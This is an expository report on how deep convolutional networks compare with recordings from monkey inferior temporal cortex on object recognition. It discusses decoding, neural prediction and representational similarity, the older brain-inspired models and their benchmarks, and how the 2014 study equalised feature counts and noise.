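# How close deep neural networks come to primate inferior temporal cortex on object recognition, and how to test the claim fairly

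## IT cortex, convolutional networks and three ways to compare them

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex, in the primate temporal lobe, is the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects by sight. Deep convolutional networks are computer programs that label photographs. Engineers built them from operations that neuroscientists had first described in the visual cortex of cats. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, reported that the best networks of the day separated object categories as well as recordings from monkey IT did. How much that result means depends on what an electrode picks up, which part of a network is compared with the recordings, and what "as well as" means.

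### The ventral visual pathway

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to area V1 at the back of the brain, then to V2, V4 and IT. Anatomists call this route the ventral visual stream. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) estimate that each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. About 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, activity in much of IT differs from image to image.

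Neurons respond to increasingly complex patterns from V1 through V4 to IT. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to short oriented edges, some V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's outline, and IT neurons to more complex shapes over a larger area of the image. This report often uses V4 as a reference point because it is the main cortical input to IT.

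Much of the evidence that IT matters for recognition comes from lesion studies. A lesion early in the pathway blinds a monkey in part of its visual field, while a monkey with an IT lesion can still see but may have trouble telling complex objects apart. DiCarlo and colleagues add that these deficits are sometimes mild or absent, probably because the animal can solve many of the tests another way. Stimulating IT neurons also biases what a monkey reports seeing.

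The chain from V1 to IT is a simplification. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that about a third of all possible connections between pairs of visual areas exist, and that signals run backwards as well as forwards. It is also not settled whether IT is a single area, or exactly which part of the human brain corresponds to it, though the lateral occipital cortex is the likely candidate.

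### Core object recognition

DiCarlo and colleagues narrow the problem of vision to what they call core object recognition, which is naming the object in an image seen for less than 200 milliseconds, with no hint about what will appear or where, and despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. The time limit comes from ordinary behaviour, since primates move their eyes every 200 to 500 milliseconds and generally know what they are looking at before the next movement. Monkeys can respond to the category of a picture within about 250 milliseconds and people within about 350, including the time it takes to move a hand.

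Object recognition is hard because an object's appearance changes. A car casts a new pattern on the retina in almost every encounter, so recognising it takes more than looking up a stored pattern.

DiCarlo and colleagues describe the brain's solution geometrically. In a space with one axis for each neuron, the whole population's response to an image is a single point, and the responses to all possible views of one car form a surface. In the retina, the surfaces for the car and a face are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. In IT they are flatter and further apart, so a flat boundary can separate them. Computing which side of that boundary a point lies on takes only a weighted sum and a threshold, which is roughly what one neuron downstream of IT could do. The pathway changes the format of the information about the object that was already in the retina, without adding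 any.

The account is about populations because single IT neurons are not much use alone. They rarely respond to just one kind of thing. A typical neuron, tested with 213 pictures of objects, responded strongly to about a tenth of them, and those pictures had nothing obvious in common.

### How recordings become features

Cadieu and colleagues implanted three electrode arrays in each of two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys looked at a red dot while 1,960 images appeared one at a time, each for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. They received a reward for holding their gaze through six to eight images and did not have to identify or sort what they saw.

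For every site and every image, the researchers counted spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image came on, since the signal takes time to reach IT. They subtracted the site's firing rate during a blank grey screen, divided by the standard deviation of that site's responses across a block of images, and averaged over 47 presentations. This gives 168 numbers for IT per image. Each number is called a feature, and the full list is the IT sample's representation of the image.

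An electrode usually picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and its unsorted recording is called a multi-unit site. Software can often separate out the spikes of individual neurons, each of which is then called a single unit. Cadieu and colleagues isolated 160 single units in IT, with only 6 presentations per image, and kept the 40 that responded most consistently to a separate set of images.

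The number of presentations matters because a neuron's spike count varies even when the same image is repeated. The variation is close to Poisson, where the variance equals the mean. If a neuron fires 5 spikes on average in the window, its count on a single presentation has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The standard deviation of the average count falls to 0.9 with 6 presentations and to 0.3 with 47.

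It is fair to ask whether a spike count is the right measure to extract. DiCarlo and colleagues report that dividing the response into slices shorter than 50 milliseconds yields no significant gain in information about object identity over a single 200-millisecond count. Cadieu and colleagues call their method a "current best-guess at a neural code".

Recordings have since grown much larger. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, by Papale, Wang and colleagues, covers responses to more than 25,000 natural images in three regions of macaque visual cortex. The *Triple-N Dataset* covers IT in five macaques that viewed 1,000 natural scenes, and *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* adds 8,794 responsive units from V1, V2 and V4 in two animals. Recordings with more images and neurons tend to repeat each image fewer times. The *Triple-N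 Dataset* user instructions list 4 to 8 presentations per image, compared with 47 in the 2014 multi-unit data.

### How a convolutional network works

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces convolutional networks to two kinds of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in cat V1. A simple cell fires when a bar of a certain orientation appears in a certain place. A complex cell responds to that orientation in any of several nearby places, and Hubel and Wiesel concluded that it gathers input from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a program that alternates layers modeled on simple cells with layers modeled on complex cells, and convolutional networks use the same arrangement.

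The eight-layer network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is a good example because it is one of the networks that Cadieu and colleagues tested. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 for each of the three colour channels, or 147 weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a dark-to-light vertical edge. The program repeats this across the whole image, moving the filter two pixels at a time. Applying the same weights at every position is called convolution. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map.

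The network then applies a simple nonlinearity that sets every negative sum to zero. Without this step, stacked layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The program then pools each feature map, keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, so the output barely changes if the edge shifts by a pixel. Complex cells tolerate small shifts in a similar way. After another step evens out contrast between maps, the layer outputs 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers.

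The second layer's filters run over those maps instead of over pixels, so they can detect combinations of edges. Zeiler and Fergus looked at which image patches activated the units in each layer most strongly. They found corners and edge-colour combinations in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The next two layers drop the spatial layout, and each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. The final layer turns its own weighted sums into a probability for each possible label.

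Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and used no brain recordings. Each photograph had one of 1,000 category names. For every batch of 128 photographs, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the predicted labels, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Seventy passes through the photographs took about 12 days on one graphics card.

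For comparisons with IT, Cadieu and colleagues used the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer, 4,096 features per image. The last layer would be a poor choice because its outputs are tied to ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The last layer computes weighted sums of the next-to-last layer's outputs, so training pushes the next-to-last layer towards a format in which weighted sums can tell categories apart. This is similar to the property that DiCarlo and colleagues attribute to IT. The format also works for new categories. Zeiler and Fergus retrained only the final layer on two other photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, and beat the best published results on both.

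Lindsay cautions that a match between the network and the brain is evidence of resemblance only if nobody built it in. This rules out layers, local filters and a growing tolerance to shifts, which engineers put into the network.

### Three things "as good as IT" can mean

One meaning is that a simple rule can decode the object's category from the network's features as accurately as from the IT recordings. The rule is typically a linear classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some images and tests the rule on others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress that the test images must show different cats and dogs, and that new recordings of responses to the old pictures are not enough. A classifier with one weight per response channel can memorise a fixed set of pictures, and would then appear to find "cat" even in the retina. They also note that successful decoding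 reveals little about mechanism: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

Another way to compare a network with IT is to test how well it predicts the responses of each recording site. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) built a "synthetic neuron" for each IT site, the weighted sum of network outputs that best matched the site's responses to a sample of images. They then tested its predictions on new images. The score is the share of the site's variation from image to image that the prediction accounts for, usually relative to a noise ceiling, which is the best score a perfect model could reach given how repeatable the recordings are. The comparison doesn't use category labels, so a site that tracks an object's size counts as much as one that tracks whether the object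 is a face.

The remaining meaning concerns geometry. Images that evoke similar patterns in the brain should also evoke similar patterns in the network. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) tested this with human brain scans in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*. They computed the dissimilarity between every pair of 118 images, once from the brain data and once from each network layer, and correlated the resulting tables. This method, representational similarity analysis, does not fit network features to sites. Lindsay sees that as both a strength and a weakness. The method compares whole populations at once and works on almost any kind of data, but it cannot give more weight to the network features that matter. Researchers still run it alongside feature fitting, as *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) does on human scans.

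A toy example shows how the answers can differ. It has four images, two of category A and two of category B, and two representations, X and Y, each with two features. The first feature tracks category, and the second tracks something irrelevant, such as how high the object sits in the picture. In X, the A images lie at (0,0) and (0,1) and the B images at (5,0) and (5,1). In Y, the A images lie at (0,0) and (0,9) and the B images at (5,0) and (5,9).

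A vertical line at 2.5 separates A from B perfectly in both X and Y, so they tie on decoding. X also predicts Y without error, because Y has the same first feature and nine times the second. Their distances differ, though. In X, each image is 1 unit from its partner and at least 5 from any image in the other category. In Y, each image is 9 units from its partner but only 5 from the nearest image in the other category. The score for comparing these geometries depends on the type of correlation used. Correlating the six distances in X with the six in Y gives about −0.26, while correlating their rank orders, which is also common practice, gives +0.5.

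Removing the second feature leaves a representation Z, in which both A images are at 0 and both B images are at 5. Decoding is still perfect, but Z cannot predict Y's second feature at all, because the best prediction from Z is the average, 4.5, for every image.

With no noise and unlimited images, matching distances would be the strictest test, followed by linear prediction and then category decoding. If the straight-line distances between images are identical in the network and IT, the network can predict IT perfectly with a linear map. If it can do that, any category that can be decoded linearly from IT can also be decoded linearly from the network. Neither implication holds in reverse. Real scores are never perfect, and the ordering then no longer holds, because a network may predict most of the variation in a site's responses but miss the part that carries the category.

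Geometry also affects how many examples a decoder needs. Suppose the decoder gets only one training image per category, the A image at (0,0) and the B image at the other height, and draws its boundary halfway between them. The two remaining images then fall on the correct side in X but on the wrong side in Y. Y does have a perfect boundary, but two examples are not enough to find it.

Matching distances do not guarantee matching neurons, because different sets of neurons can produce the same geometry (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021, *Neural tuning and representational geometry*). Rotating X by 45 degrees changes no distance, but each feature then mixes category with height and would look like a different kind of cell in a recording. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) defends such measures on the grounds that the changes they ignore (shifts, uniform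 rescaling, rotations) are close to the ones that leave decoding accuracy unaffected. A match in geometry therefore gives some information about what the rest of the brain could read out.

Recent work makes the gaps harder to dismiss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple multi-layer networks that compute exactly the same function and finds that their similarity scores can vary unpredictably unless extra constraints determine a single internal solution. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) presents systems built so that the usual similarity measures match while the organisation of the individual units' responses differs.

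### Why a naive comparison misleads

The title of Cadieu and colleagues' paper makes a claim about decoding. They also ran the other two tests, on which the networks did less well, and they leave open whether the networks use mechanisms like the brain's. Even the decoding comparison is easy to get wrong if one simply trains one classifier on the network's features and another on the recordings, then checks which scores higher.

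That compares 4,096 network features with 168 recording sites, which sample a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT. If an electrode recorded only the second feature of Y, a decoder using its signal would identify the category at chance, even though the cortex separates the categories perfectly.

The recordings are also noisy, whereas the network returns the same numbers every time it is given the same image. Suppose a brain area and a network both have representation X, but the brain's first feature is measured with random noise whose standard deviation is 2.5. About 16% of the readings will then land on the wrong side of the line, so the network will score 100% and the brain 84%, even though the underlying representations are identical. More generally, Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when decoding from a brain is imperfect, it is hard to tell whether the errors come from the neurons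 or from the measurement.

Recording from too few sites, or from noisy ones, makes a network look closer to IT than it is, and easy images make every system look good. Yamins and colleagues tested people, IT, V4 and a range of older models at three levels of variation in object appearance. When position, size and orientation were fixed, the V4 recordings did as well as IT and people, and even simple models came close. When objects could appear at any angle, anywhere in the frame and over a 2.5-fold range of sizes, IT still matched people, but V4 and the older models did far worse.

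## Older brain-inspired models and the images that exposed them

James DiCarlo's group at MIT, which included Yamins and colleagues, had been showing since 2008 that easy images make weak models look better than they are. The group used a deliberately crude model of area V1 to do so. Yamins and colleagues tested that model again in their 2014 study, along with a model of V2 and a model of the whole pathway called HMAX. All three were based on what neuroscientists knew about the visual cortex, and all three performed badly.

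### How the older models compute

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, based their V1-like model on well-known properties of simple cells. The model converts a picture to grey, shrinks it until the longer side is 150 pixels, and evens out contrast by comparing each pixel with its immediate neighbours. It then applies 96 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the patch's border, so its output is large wherever the picture contains an edge or stripes of the same orientation and width. The 96 filters cover 16 orientations at 6 stripe widths.

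A threshold then sets negative outputs to 0 and outputs above 1 to 1, much as a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero or exceed a maximum. A second normalisation scales each output down where the filters around it are also very active. Finally, the program shrinks each filter's output map to 30 by 30 numbers, so the 96 maps give 86,400 features.

The filters are fixed in advance, and the model has no mechanism for recognising an object that has moved, changed size or turned. If a car moves a quarter of the way across the frame, the same filters respond, but their outputs appear seven or eight cells further along in each map. A linear classifier receives these as different features, so the weights it learned for the old position help little. Pinto and colleagues therefore call this a "null" model, which should fail at real object recognition. According to *A High-Throughput Screening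 Approach*, a later paper from the same line of work, the model's score is a lower bound on the amount of trivial regularity in a set of test images.

The V2-like model comes from Freeman and Simoncelli's *Metamers of the ventral stream*. It also starts with oriented filters, but a second stage multiplies the outputs of particular pairs. A product is large only if both outputs are large, so the feature responds to a conjunction, such as two edges that meet at an angle. The model then averages the products over windows of the image, which discards the conjunction's exact position within each window. Cadieu and colleagues obtained 24,316 features per image from this model.

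HMAX goes further up the pathway. The version in the 2014 study is by Mutch and Lowe, in *Object class recognition and localization using sparse features with limited receptive fields* (2008). Like the Neocognitron, it alternates simple and complex layers:

1. The first simple layer applies Gabor filters at 12 orientations to ten copies of the image, each somewhat smaller than the last.
2. The first complex layer keeps the largest output of each orientation within a neighbourhood of 10 by 10 positions and two adjacent image sizes. A small shift or change of size then makes little difference.
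3. The second simple layer compares patches of those outputs with stored templates. The response is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows.
4. The second complex layer keeps only the best match for each template, which gives one feature per template. The 2014 study used 4,096.

The program copies its templates from random places in random training images, so many show background. Mutch and Lowe rely on the final classifier to give the useless ones low weights or discard them. They call this way of learning features "still quite crude".

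### Depth and training

Cadieu and colleagues count 3 to 4 layers in the earlier brain-inspired models and typically 7 to 9 in the new networks, though the exact count depends on the convention. If a simple layer and the complex layer above it count as one, HMAX has two layers. Counted the same way, the Zeiler and Fergus network and the network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to set a record on ImageNet in 2012 each have seven layers up to the point where Cadieu and colleagues read out their features.

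The two generations differ at least as much in how they were trained. Researchers set the older models' parameters by hand, or fitted them to unlabelled images or a few thousand labelled ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on about 15 million labelled photographs in 22,000 categories, then trained it further on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. In HMAX, labels affect only the classifier and which templates are kept, whereas in the deep networks every classification error during training changes the filters, down to the first layer.

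The third deep network in the 2014 study fits this pattern less well. Yamins and colleagues built it with hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), a procedure that automatically searches many convolutional designs and combines those that make up for each other's errors. The resulting network has four layers and 1,250 features. The search used images of rendered objects on random backgrounds, similar in style to the later test images but with different objects, categories and backgrounds.

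### A photograph test that a V1 model could pass

In the mid-2000s the usual test of an object recognition system was Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 photographs in 101 categories plus one category of backgrounds. Guessing would get less than 1% correct, so scores above 40% looked like substantial progress.

Pinto and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their V1-like features and got 61% correct with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30. The best figures in Mutch and Lowe's table of published results were 59% and 66%, and Mutch and Lowe's own HMAX model had reached 51% and 56%. A classifier trained on raw pixels got only 16% and 17%, so the V1-like features helped. Yet the V1-like model, which had no way of coping with moved or turned objects, matched or beat systems designed to cope with them. Only a hybrid of several of those systems had a higher reported score.

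Pinto and colleagues suspected that the V1-like model did well because of the photographs, rather than because its merits had been overlooked. People had composed most of the photographs, so the object's position was far from random and the background tended to match the category. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, an independent critique, had already found that most of the images contain little clutter and show a centred object in a stereotypical pose.

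Mutch and Lowe's model also did better on these photographs when they reduced its tolerance to position and size. The model originally searched the whole image for the best match to each template. When they restricted the search to places close to where the template had come from, the score with 15 training images rose from 40% to 48%, the largest gain from any of their changes. One reason for the restriction was that a search of the whole image can pick up stray matches in the background.

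To decide between the explanations, Pinto and colleagues made a test that looks much easier, with only two categories, cars and planes, and a handful of objects in each. They rendered the objects from three-dimensional computer models, which let them control exactly how much position, size and pose varied. As the variation grew, the V1-like model's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. More training barely helped; at one intermediate level of variation, going from 100 to 1,530 training images per category raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

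A model that could sort photographs into 102 categories couldn't tell cars from planes when the objects' position and orientation varied. The number of categories and the complexity of the photographs were therefore poor guides to how hard a test was.

### The reply from computer vision, and the 2011 test

Six computer vision researchers, including LeCun, Mutch and Lowe, replied in *Object Recognition, Computer Vision, and the Caltech 101* that the collection deliberately lacks variation in position, size and pose. Its makers wanted to test a system that already tolerated such changes, and to concentrate on the differences between members of a category. The six researchers conceded that the correlation between objects and backgrounds is a concern and that the threshold for a good score should probably rise. They also predicted that many existing systems, unlike the V1-like model, would deal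 "fairly well" with the test of cars against planes.

In 2011, Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues tested this in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*. They compared five leading feature sets with two baselines, raw pixels and the V1-like model. Four of the sets (SIFT, PHOW, PHOG and Geometric Blur) came from computer vision and summarise local edges in different ways. The fifth was Mutch and Lowe's version of HMAX. The researchers first checked that each of the five matched or slightly exceeded its published score on Caltech-101, so that a poor result could not be blamed on a faulty implementation.

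The new task was again to tell cars from planes, with 150 training and 150 test images per category and a different natural scene behind every object. It had seven levels of difficulty, from no variation to rotations of up to 90 degrees combined with large changes in position and size. Most of the feature sets did no better than the V1-like model, and some did worse than raw pixels. Only HMAX was clearly better than both baselines. The prediction in the reply therefore held for HMAX, which two of the reply's signatories had built, but failed for most of the other models.

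This ranking could have depended on arbitrary choices, so Pinto and colleagues repeated the comparison at a middle level of difficulty with new images, with three times as many training images, with animals and boats in place of cars and planes, and with all four categories together. The order of the feature sets hardly changed. The rank correlation between pairs of these tests averaged 0.95 and never fell below 0.86. When they removed one type of variation at a time, the average agreement with the original ranking was 0.90, though the lowest value was 0.64.

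HMAX coped much better when an object changed position than when it turned to show another side. The design explains this fairly well. HMAX takes the best match over many positions and sizes, which helps it find a familiar pattern somewhere else, but a car seen from behind presents different patterns. Mutch and Lowe had suggested that a deeper hierarchy might do better where pose varies widely.

People find such images easy. Pinto, Majaj and colleagues (2010), in *Human versus machine*, compared people with the leading feature sets of the time on this kind of test and found that the machines did far worse. Another study, *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, found that choosing a few especially informative features, a popular way of improving HMAX-like models, did not fix their poor performance at high variation. Beyond a certain amount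 of variation, objects of the same category no longer formed a cluster in the models' features.

### The 1,960 images of the 2014 study

Cadieu and colleagues used a harder version of the same approach. Their 1,960 images cover seven categories: animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each category has seven objects, all three-dimensional computer models, and each object appears in 40 images.

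For every image, a program chose the object's size, position and pose at random. Size could vary over two octaves, a fourfold range, although Yamins and colleagues, who used a larger version of the same set, give the range as about 2.5-fold. Position could vary across the full width of the image, and the object could face in any direction, including upside down. The program then placed the object on a photograph of a scene and faded the picture out towards a circular edge. The images are grey, so colour can't help identify the object.

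Each background appears only once and is chosen independently of the object. A plane sometimes appears in the sky or a car on a street by chance, but the background usually gives no information about the category. This matters because a decoder uses whatever separates the categories in its training images. If most planes appeared against open sky, a feature that responds to large smooth areas would predict "plane" quite well without representing anything about planes. The decoder would score highly, but the score alone would not show whether it had relied on the object or the background.

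In the 2011 comparison, for example, Geometric Blur did very well on cars and planes against a plain black background and very badly when the same kinds of object appeared on natural scenes. Either clutter disrupts it, or it relies on background cues that the test had removed. This weakness had not shown up on ordinary photographs, where backgrounds and objects go together.

Cadieu and colleagues acknowledge that the image set omits several features of natural scenes. Lighting and surface texture do not vary in a controlled way, the objects do not bend, and nothing stands in front of them. The images also lack natural context, such as the streets around cars or the tables under fruit, which both brains and networks may normally use.

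### Every feature and no added noise

Before comparing the models with the brain, Cadieu and colleagues checked that the images were hard. They used all of each model's features, added no noise, and measured how well the features predicted the category of images left out of the fit. They used a method called kernel analysis, which scores predictions from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) for rules ranging from very simple to very complex.

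The V1-like and V2-like models scored close to 0 however complex the rule was. HMAX did slightly better. The deep networks did far better, with the best scores above 0.5. Zeiler and Fergus's network scored highest, followed by Krizhevsky and colleagues' network and then HMO.

The number of features can't explain the gap. The V1-like model has 21 times as many as either of the two leading networks, and HMAX has the same number as they do. HMO beat all three older models with the fewest features of any. The comparison provides little other evidence about causes, because the generations of models differ simultaneously in depth, in the amount of training data and in how the labels shape the filters. Cadieu and colleagues see only "cursory evidence" that more layers help.

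A score above 0.5 also left plenty of room for improvement. With a linear classifier trained on four fifths of the images and tested on the rest, the networks named the category correctly about 77% of the time. People who saw each image for 100 milliseconds averaged 85%, and guessing would give 14%. Unlike the classifier, the people had not studied labelled examples from the set, so Cadieu and colleagues infer that the real gap was probably larger.

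### The 2013 benchmark

A year earlier, the group had compared algorithms with recordings from the same sites in IT and V4 in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2013). The images showed the same seven categories at three levels of variation. At the low level, only the object and the background changed. At the high level, position, size and pose also varied, over the same wide ranges as in the 2014 set.

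Besides the V1-like model and Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, they tested three other algorithms. They chose the first from about 500 three-layer convolutional designs because it performed best on other rendered images. Adam Coates and colleagues had trained the second on millions of unlabelled internet images in 2012. The third, by Quoc Le and colleagues, also from 2012, had learned from ten million unlabelled images and then from ImageNet's labels.

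| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT recordings | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 recordings | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| V1-like model | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best three-layer design | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Coates and colleagues' model | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Le and colleagues' model | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues' network | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

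These scores also come from a form of kernel analysis, but on a different scale from the 2014 scores. A value near 0.5 in the last column is poor, judging by the V1-like model's score of 0.52.

On images with low variation, the V1-like model scores not far below IT, and the best three-layer model scores above it. On images with high variation, every model except Krizhevsky and colleagues' network drops to about the level of V4 or below, while that network scores higher than IT. Cadieu and colleagues called this "a major milestone".

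Le and colleagues' model was trained on millions of images, used ImageNet's labels and supplied 69,696 features, yet it barely outperformed V4 on images with high variation. Large amounts of data and labels were evidently not enough without the right network and training procedure, though the benchmark results don't show which part of the procedure made the difference.

The network's apparent win over IT is more doubtful than the older models' failure. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had 4,096 noiseless features, while the IT score came from 168 noisy recording sites. Cadieu and colleagues estimated what IT would score with unlimited sites by fitting a curve to the scores from smaller samples. The estimate was 0.75 at high variation, the same as the network's score, and 0.91 at medium variation, compared with the network's 0.85. Correcting for the number of sites, even without correcting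 for noise, therefore produces a tie at high variation and puts IT ahead at medium variation. The extrapolation is uncertain, but so is a lead of 0.03 that disappears when the extrapolation is applied. The first version of their paper also contained miscalculated values for V4, IT and the three-layer models, which a later version corrected.

### Are rendered objects on random backgrounds a fair test?

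Monkeys and people rarely see an upside-down chair in front of unrelated scenery. A sceptic could say that the older models failed because the images are strange, and that success on them has little to do with real-world vision.

Pinto and colleagues had answered part of this in 2008. They argued that a rendered set can cover the range of images one object produces better than the same number of posed photographs can, and may be more natural in that respect. With rendering, the experimenter also knows exactly what varies and can increase the difficulty step by step. In the 2011 paper, they granted that badly designed synthetic tests may fail to predict real-world performance, and they recommended rendered images as a complement to photographs. The 2014 paper describes its images as "arguably not fully 'natural'" but highly complex.

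The older models failed because of variation in position, size and pose, not because the images were strange. In the 2013 benchmark, the V1-like model scored 0.84 on rendered objects with random backgrounds when these were fixed, against 0.90 for IT. Its score fell when variation was added. Familiarity with rendered images doesn't explain which models did well either. The two best networks of 2014 were trained on photographs, and they beat HMO, whose designers had tuned it on rendered scenes. The three-layer design of 2013 was tuned similarly and still scored only 0.53 at high variation.

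The comparison with the brain is harder to defend in this way, because unusual images could handicap either side. Networks trained on photographs may have learned to use context that the test withholds, and the monkeys had little or no experience of several of the categories outside the laboratory. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, a later study with a similar design, defends removing context as a way to study tolerance to variation by itself, but also calls for controlled experiments on lighting, texture, occlusion and the fit between an object and its surroundings. A network that does as well as IT when a whole car varies in angle and size might still do worse when a tree hides half the car.

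## How the 2014 study equalised feature counts and noise

The group's 2013 benchmark corrected for the small number of recording sites but not for their noise. Researchers can't record from every neuron in IT or remove all the noise from a recording, but they can easily discard most of a network's features and add noise to the rest. For the 2014 study, Cadieu and colleagues did this until the networks and the neural recordings had the same number of features and about the same amount of noise.

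### The recording sites

Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) describe the recordings in more detail in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*. Each monkey had one electrode array in V4 and two in IT, all in the left hemisphere. Each array was a 10-by-10 grid with 96 working electrodes, for a total of 576 across the two animals. The electrodes were 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres apart. The researchers kept the 296 sites that responded most strongly to a separate set of images. One monkey supplied 58 IT sites and 70 V4 sites, and the other supplied 110 IT sites and 58 V4 sites. At a multi-unit site, the equipment logged a spike whenever the voltage crossed a threshold of about three times its usual fluctuation.

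The 168 IT sites include 76 in the posterior part, 75 in the central part and only 17 in the anterior part, which lies furthest along the pathway. Majaj and colleagues found no significant difference between the three parts in how well they supported recognition, although with 17 anterior sites they could have detected only a large difference.

Recording from one hemisphere also puts V4 at a small disadvantage. The left hemisphere responds mainly to the right half of the visual field, and this bias is stronger in V4 than in IT. When the object appeared on the left, decoding accuracy fell by about 20% for V4 and about 3% for IT. Objects appear all over the frame in the 2014 images, so V4's scores are probably a little lower than they would be with electrodes on both sides.

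Collecting 47 repetitions took weeks because each image appeared only once per recording block, and an electrode may not pick up exactly the same neurons every day. To test the effect of this, Majaj and colleagues averaged six presentations from a single day, then six from different days, and ran the same 64 recognition tests on both. For IT, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. Drift between days therefore had little effect on which tests were easy and which were hard, though it still adds to the variation between repetitions.

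Cadieu and colleagues used 280 extra images of seven new objects to choose the 40 most consistent of the 160 single units. To measure consistency, they split each unit's repetitions into two groups, averaged each group, and checked how well the two averages agreed across images. Choosing on the test images would have favoured units whose noise happened to repeat there.

### Matching the number of features

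In the main comparison, the researchers used 80 multi-unit sites from IT, 80 from V4 and 80 features from each network. In the single-unit comparison, they used 40 of each. They repeated the multi-unit analysis with 10 to 160 sites or features, which shows whether a result depends on the choice of 80.

Judging by spike counts, each multi-unit site pools about four or five neurons, so 80 sites count as 80 features but draw on roughly 320 to 400 neurons. Neighbouring neurons do not respond to exactly the same things, so Cadieu and colleagues checked whether pooling blurred the signal by comparing multi-unit sites with single units, using six presentations per image for both. One multi-unit site was about as useful as five unselected single units, which suggests that, for this task, a site was roughly as informative as its neurons would have been separately. The 40 selected single units performed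 better per neuron than the multi-unit sites.

Cadieu and colleagues suggest that pooling nearby neurons averages away noise, and perhaps also variation unrelated to category. The lost detail might matter for other tasks, such as telling similar objects apart. The researchers could not easily pool the networks' features in the same way. Nearby neurons in IT tend to have related preferences, but units in a fully connected layer have no positions, so they have no neighbours to average with. The multi-unit comparison therefore probably favours IT, because it compares pools of neurons with individual network units. The single-unit comparison uses individual neurons instead.

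The networks' features were also prepared differently. For Krizhevsky and colleagues' network, each feature is one unit's output for the central part of the image. For Zeiler and Fergus's network, it is the average of one unit's outputs for ten versions of the image: the centre, the four corners, and a mirror image of each. Averaging should make a feature less sensitive to the object's exact position. Equalising the feature counts does not remove this advantage, because an average over ten versions still counts as one feature.

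### What a sample of 80 features can miss

Taking the same number of features from both sides makes the comparison of samples fair, but a sample can misrepresent the full set it came from. Suppose a network's 4,096 features are really 80 distinct ones, each appearing about 51 times. A decoder that uses all 4,096 has all 80 distinct features, and the copies do no harm. Now draw 80 of the 4,096 at random. Some will be copies of each other, and each distinct feature has about a 36% chance of being left out, so the sample contains only about 51 distinct features on average. If the missing 29 help to separate the categories, the sample scores lower than 80 different features would.

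The curves from 10 to 160 features give some information about this. In the example, a draw of 10 features would contain nine or ten distinct ones, while a draw of 160 would contain about 70. The network's score would rise quickly at first, then flatten once most of the added features were copies. If a network's score is still rising at 160, it has not run out of useful features, though the curve can't show where the score will level off.

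Copies can help when there is noise. If each copy has its own random error, averaging two copies halves the variance of the error, and averaging 51 divides it by 51. A brain with unreliable neurons could therefore benefit from having many that do nearly the same job. Sampling 80 sites would then hide much of that benefit.

The researchers could instead compress each network to the 80 weighted sums of its features that preserve the most variation. In the example, this would recover all 80 distinct features. But it would be unfair to IT, because the researchers can't compute weighted sums over millions of neurons they did not record. Sampling the network's features is closer to how an electrode array records from the cortex. With sampling, the comparison measures how much a typical feature contributes alongside a few dozen others, but doesn't show how the complete representations would compare.

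### How many neurons human-level accuracy would take

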